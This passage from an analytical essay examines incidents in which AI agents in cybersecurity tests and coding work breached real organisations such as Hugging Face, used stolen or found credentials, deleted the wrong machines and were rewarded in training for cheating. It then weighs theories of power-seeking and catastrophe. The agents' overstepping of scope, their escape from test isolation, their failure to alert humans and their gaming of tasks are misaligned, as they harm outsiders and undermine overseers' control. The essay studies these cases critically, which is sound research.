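As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated, so the attack didn't help them even with their own goal. Soares argued that an error in a system's model of the world limits what it can do. Here, such an error led the agents to do damage that a better-informed optimiser would have had no reason to do.

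### Were they outcome optimisers?

Some of the agents do seem to have reasoned only about the outcome. One agent considered tampering with the scoring process, estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, and dropped the idea. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, the agent weighs only its own chances and doesn't mention whether tampering was allowed.

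Other agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. They wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective", and sometimes noted that they would gain nothing. An agent that optimised only its own task would not do this. Nobody had asked these agents to help one another, so the stated objective does not account for everything they pursued.

Some of the agents showed some concern for outsiders. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

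Such scruples rarely made much difference. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". These agents seem to have given other people's interests some weight, but so little that almost anything could override them. The effect on the people at Hugging Face was much the same as if the agents had ignored their interests entirely.

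### Impossible tasks and rewarded cheating

OpenAI's own mistakes explain why the agents could get so far, though not why they tried to get out. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrative control of an internal software service. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

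The tasks partly explain that. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent whose task is impossible can succeed only by breaking a condition, as in Unfinished-Bench. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave when their tasks have an ordinary solution.

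OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which the website didn't allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Both earned a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and in one of those runs, attempts to access systems outside the task also became more common. We would expect this if training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Neither incompetence nor a fault in one test would explain it.

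Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to probe their environment and join the message board. Varying how long a model may reason largely avoids differences in safety training, so this is some of the better evidence that stronger search does more damage. But an agent with more time also spends more time stuck, and repeated failure may matter more than the number of options it considers.

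Missing instructions also seem to have contributed. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its programming customers use. In some tests, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The agents in the attack had already recognised that it was out of scope, so the added instructions probably made the models take a limit they already knew about more seriously. The different software may also have contributed to the drop.

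Much of the behaviour in the July attack had occurred before, though not on that scale. According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents had built a similar message board during training in May and had taken over the internal software service in June. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

### Targets that turned out to be real

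After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The models had to find a flag on the network of a fictional company. Anthropic told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left the machines online. Nobody had told the models to attack only simulated targets, because everyone involved believed the models couldn't reach any others.

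In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never caused it to stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Instead, the package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The model had not known that the security company existed, so the first harm was a by-product of its attack on the fictional one. An internal Anthropic model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

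Anthropic regards the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the internal model, which acted on false information and stopped when it learned the truth. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's account mentions that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

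Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise some security certificates and partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. Suppose that finding the flag earns 1 point and harming a real company loses 1,000. An agent that counted both would go ahead only if it were more than 99.9% sure that the company was fake, and the model's evidence was far too weak to justify that confidence. That it considered the question at all suggests some concern for real companies, but a system with much concern would have looked harder for the answer. The false prompt and the model's readiness to believe it were both major causes of the damage.

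An agent can cause trouble when it isn't told what it is allowed to do, even if nobody gives it false information. In an account of tests by outside organisations, OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute authorised agents to attack simulated networks but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, one involving an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. The Institute said the missing explanation may have contributed.

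### Deleting the wrong things

Ordinary programming work produces less dramatic cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. In one of the card's examples, recounted by the security company NeuralTrust, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (software versions of computers). When the model couldn't find them, it deleted three others without asking and stopped programs still running on them. In another example, it found credentials in a hidden store on the user's machine and used them without permission.

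The software vendor Hyrax (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model is too eager to finish and reads instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". This is close to the point about background conditions in the argument. The explanation fits the credentials case well if the credentials helped the model continue its work. It fits the virtual machines case much less well, because deleting the wrong three machines did not remove the three the user had named. The model may have inferred that the user had the names wrong, or it may have been pursuing a cruder goal, such as having three fewer machines.

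Few people would think to tell an assistant not to delete their home directory, where a computer keeps a user's own files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that GPT-5.6 deleted home directories in a handful of cases where users had let it run without the usual protections. It was trying to change the location of a temporary directory and erased the home directory by accident. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake". The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, attributes deletions by the model partly to misalignment. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible for the home directories, because deleting them did not help with the task and a model that had foreseen the deletion would almost certainly have chosen a different command.

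OpenAI tested whether models avoided accidentally destroying a user's data while they worked, and the results also suggest that data loss comes mainly from incompetence. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. If stronger search were the main cause, we would expect the largest model to score lowest. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, so newer models don't always do better.

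An agent can do drastic damage and still fail at its task. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. One agent was trying to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. It put its goal above the unstated condition that it should still be able to use email, but it failed to protect the secret, so it was not a competent optimiser either.

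If the argument is right, agents will cause damage when the damage itself, or the action that causes it, helps with their task, and they would go ahead even if they foresaw the damage. Some of the incidents fit this description much better than others.

| Incident | Did the agent expect to benefit? | Did it recognise the harm? | What did it do then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Usually | Nearly always continued |
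| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Yes | Eventually | Continued |
| Mythos 5 and the software package | Yes | Considered it, then dismissed it | Continued |
| Anthropic's internal model | Yes | Eventually | Stopped |
| Wrong virtual machines | Unclear | Only afterwards, as far as is known | Admitted that work might be lost |
| Home directories | No | Apparently not | No choice to make |

The Hugging Face attack and the Opus 4.7 runs are the best support for the argument. In both, the agents' task was to break into something, and their developers had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. These cases show that some agents will knowingly harm outsiders to finish a job, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent would do so while booking a flight or fixing a program.

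### What the public record leaves out

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure between people and agents. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. When agents had more autonomy, the harm could reach people who had never used the agent, or happen before anyone could stop it. In one case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug, but it bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

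We can't use this collection to count how many incidents fit the argument. It includes chatbots that upset their users as well as agents that destroyed data. News reports also often leave out what the agent could do and who had to approve its actions. Without a record of the agent's reasoning, we may not be able to tell whether it deleted data to complete its task or by mistake.

Many incidents are also missing. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 of the 2,775 did. The two databases they used also overlap little. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If the databases collected incidents independently of each other, there would be about 53 such incidents in total, and the two databases together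 contain 30 of them. This estimate is crude because one incident can have different titles and both databases rely on press coverage. It also can't include incidents that nobody reported.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic looked for them only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the security company Xbow then revealed that one of its agents had broken into a system and stolen credentials seven months earlier, during a laboratory test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. That count does not include incidents at companies that never searched their logs.

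The public record also leaves out uneventful work. Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the number of runs searched. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a breach, about one in 23,500. If such runs were independent, a developer who checked a thousand of them would have a 96% chance of finding no breach. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Such behaviour seldom makes the news, so incident reports make agents look more relentless than they usually are.

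Developers also control much of the evidence about their own incidents. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered, agreed its questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that training rewarded cheating comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the research model that did most of the damage. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to review the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

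## From collateral damage to catastrophe

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into one company's servers. A global catastrophe would take more than a stronger version of the same agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. It is meant to supply two towns, but a fault in its objective makes it supply only one during certain storms. This could do serious harm in the other town without threatening anyone else. He would worry far more about a system that hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, such a system could actively work against people trying to stop it.

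The argument about side effects needs four further premises to reach a catastrophe:

1. *Reach.* The objective extends far enough in space and time that resources all over the world could raise the score.
2. *Ability.* The system can act on that scale.
3. *Coupling.* Most of what people value depends on things that the system could use to raise the score.
4. *No timely correction.* Nobody stops or redirects the system before the damage becomes permanent.

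If one of these premises fails, the damage probably stays local, although an accident that the objective doesn't penalise, such as the escape of a pathogen, could be global even if the task was small. The premises aren't independent, because a system with a far-reaching objective has a reason to increase its abilities and to prevent people from correcting it.

### Means that suit almost any end

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that certain means are useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as examples.

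Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders locked ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could climb them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) gave an early mathematical version of this argument, which divides the universe into regions. Thorstad (2024) explains its results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. If an agent is indifferent to a region and can gain by using its resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts something from it. Even an agent that cares about the region will take its resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the region's condition can matter to it. For example, if the region's condition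 can make a difference of at most 5 points to the agent, and its resources would add 8 points elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He adds that designers choose how much weight each region gets, so if they give a high weight to the region where people live, resources should flow towards people. That is a good answer for things the designers remember to include, but an outcome optimiser is indifferent to everything its objective omits, so the result applies to it directly.

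A means can be useful without being worth pursuing. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time more. Carlsmith replies that much depends on the effort required. Most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable system might find power nearly that easy to get.

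Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that costs fall as intelligence rises unless we know what the agent wants. This is right for an agent whose desires are unknown, but an outcome optimiser's only cost is a loss of score, and greater ability will often reduce that loss.

### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

The best-known formal support for instrumental convergence is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four co-authors. They consider an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, one action lets the agent reach every state a second action does, and possibly more. If no other action leads to those states, then at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

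Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or walk down a corridor and settle in one of three rooms. It cares only about where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other 18. With 999 rooms, it would prefer to stay on in 99.9% of the possible assignments.

Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state $s$ as

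$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in that state, $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the agent can collect starting from there, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which it discounts rewards at each step. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Power in this sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and it need not involve power over anyone.

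The theorem describes the best behaviour for a given reward function. It doesn't show that training produces agents that behave optimally, or that designers are equally likely to choose every reward function. Turner and his co-authors only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument relies less on mathematics, and he tries to avoid assuming that AI systems maximise anything. It concerns systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

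| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
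| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the figures unstable, and alternative figures that seemed reasonable gave him totals from about 1% to 40%. Treating the first two premises as certain would raise the original total only to about 10%, so most of the disagreement must be about the middle three.

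The argument has no premise about coupling. He thinks a permanent loss of human control is very probably catastrophic, whatever the systems then do. The argument also does not cover every harmful side effect, since the grid that neglects a town during storms does not satisfy the fourth premise.

He also describes how instrumental convergence could fail. A cleverer version of the grid system might plan carefully to favour one town but never consider plans that involve seeking power, because training had discouraged such plans. He takes this possibility seriously, but it seems to him "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking useful plans that it was able to recognise.

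### Counting goals

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the risk argument requires. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. The theorem is also compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because its reward function favours doing so.

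He then questions the counting of possible reward functions. Suppose that someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four actions, helping comes first in only a quarter of the arrangements, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to mug her. A count of possible reward functions helps predict what designers will get only if they have very little control over the result.

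Thorstad's sharpest example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are still three rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. By the reasoning that made agents avoid shutdown, most of them should now choose to enter Dreamland. If they would, we have an easy way to make them safe. But if they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see the dream states as much the same, then the number of states was always a poor guide to its behaviour.

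This is a serious problem for arguments that assume we don't know a system's goals, but it matters much less when we do know them. Even if Dreamland has many kinds of sheep to count, a system that earns points for every paperclip does worse there than in a factory.

Thorstad also complains that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so, even though language models can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Carlsmith's report, which is older, gives the same partial answer as Yudkowsky, that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it.

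As a simple fix, Thorstad suggests multiplying the value of each action by the estimated probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. An ordinary plan worth 10 points with a 99% chance of approval would score 9.9, and a drastic one worth 100 with a 5% chance would score 5. But a drastic plan worth 1,000 with the same 5% chance would score 50, so the fix fails when the stakes are high. He also suggests ignoring any action whose probability of approval falls below a threshold. This avoids the problem but still relies on the estimated probability, and a strong search could find actions for which that estimate is too high.

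Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are like a random draw. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has a separate random attitude to every way the world could turn out. In any one-off choice between two actions, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to seize resources than to leave them alone.

When there are more options or several stages, he finds that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choices that lead to more choices. For example, suppose ten prizes appear one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits on the first day nine times in ten.

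A preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette, so she will probably play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

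His result undermines the inference from "we don't know what it will want" to "it will probably destroy us". But Sia is a poor model of an outcome optimiser. She has a preference about every difference between possible worlds, whereas an outcome optimiser ranks all worlds by the same score and is indifferent to most differences between them. If taking a resource raises that score with no offsetting loss, an outcome optimiser takes it, so it is no longer equally likely to take the resource or leave it.

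### What a convincing model would need

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model must contain to help settle such disputes. They consider the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction, which they call "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether such extreme optimisation is possible.

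The argument from collateral damage to catastrophe has four steps. First, our attempts to specify what we value will be imperfect. Second, an imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to take the world apart, because almost anything in it can serve as a resource. Third, people need their bodies and surroundings to survive, so taking enough of the world apart would kill them. Fourth, restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through people, copy itself, disable the restriction or do something nobody foresaw.

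They compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle the matter, however precise it is. By similar reasoning, a model of extinction risk has to meet five conditions:

- Its designers have at least tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the world.
- The things people care about are not basic elements of the model, as they would be in a game with buttons marked "help" and "harm".
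- The agent can alter or dismantle almost everything.
- Human extinction is a possible outcome.
- There is at least one of the ways around restrictions that the argument describes.

A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out the near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets the five conditions but is far too complicated for this. Experts can solve simple decision problems, but these leave out too much to meet all five conditions. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives treats well-being as a single number, so it fails the second condition.

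Experiments may not settle the hypothesis, because testing it directly could require increasingly powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be invisible to current scientific methods. This should lower confidence on both sides, since toy models are equally weak guides whether or not they end in catastrophe. However, they also suggest splitting the question into parts. The July attack, in which agents got around their isolation, provided evidence about the fourth step without anyone having to build a system that could threaten everyone.

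### A flight and a company

We can also check the premises one at a time for known objectives. Suppose one outcome optimiser has to book a seat on a flight this Friday, and another has to maximise a company's profit over thirty years. Neither gives weight to anything else.

| Premise | Book a flight | Maximise profit for thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fails in practice | Holds |
| Ability | Unnecessary for the task | Unknown, with decades to gain it |
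| Coupling | Holds for seats, fails for most other things | Holds for many things, less clearly for survival |
| No timely correction | Usually fails | Plausible |

If the airline's website has a 99.5% chance of working, no other plan can add more than 0.005 to the first system's score. Taking over the airline's computers therefore scores lower if it has more than a 0.5% chance of backfiring, for instance because the airline notices and blocks the account. The system might still cancel a stranger's reservation if that was less likely to backfire. Gallow similarly argues that an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by acquiring advanced technology first.

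The argument for side effects therefore holds in the flight example, but the argument for catastrophe fails because the booking agent's reach is too limited. Carlsmith agrees that short-term objectives give weaker reasons to seek power, but he warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. If the booking agent could take over the airline in a second at no risk, its deadline would no longer protect anyone. Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is about that extreme, so an agent that can barely use a website is little evidence for or against it.

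Suppose that ordinary management of the company earns 1 unit of profit a year, or 30 over 30 years. The system could instead give up three years' profit to gain control of the company's suppliers and rivals, then earn 2 units a year for the remaining 27 years, or 54 in total. Even with a 40% chance that the company is closed down and earns nothing, this plan has an expected profit of 0.6 × 54 = 32.4 units, which is still more than 30. The system would accept a risk of up to 44%, compared with half a per cent for the flight. If it had only five years, the plan would earn at most 4 units instead of 5, so the system would have no reason to try it.

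Instrumental convergence therefore applies to the company without any theorem about random goals, because being switched off would cost it years of profit. The argument from coupling is weaker, because profit requires customers who can pay and courts that enforce contracts, so a plan that killed the customers would ordinarily score badly. Pollution, captured regulators and concentrated control are easier to predict than extinction. This dependence on people would disappear if automated companies could prosper by trading with each other, or if the objective were a number in an account that the system could alter directly.

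Owners could periodically correct the system's objective, which can prevent much of the loss if done in time. But they would be reluctant to interfere with a plan that doubled their profits while harming other people. Carlsmith also expects competition to push companies towards automating long-term work. Kovarik and colleagues add that a system trained on repeated human feedback may learn to maximise approval over the long term.

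Thorstad's objection about amoral agents is strongest here, because the case assumes that the system values nothing except profit. A company would more likely use a language model that had learned human norms and been instructed to obey the law. Li and colleagues found very large differences between such models in how often they broke constraints to reach a target, so whether the argument applies at all could depend on which model the company chose. A model that often broke rules would also do so while it was still weak enough for people to stop it. Carlsmith counts such early warnings among his main reasons for thinking that damage on the scale of a trillion dollars might never happen.
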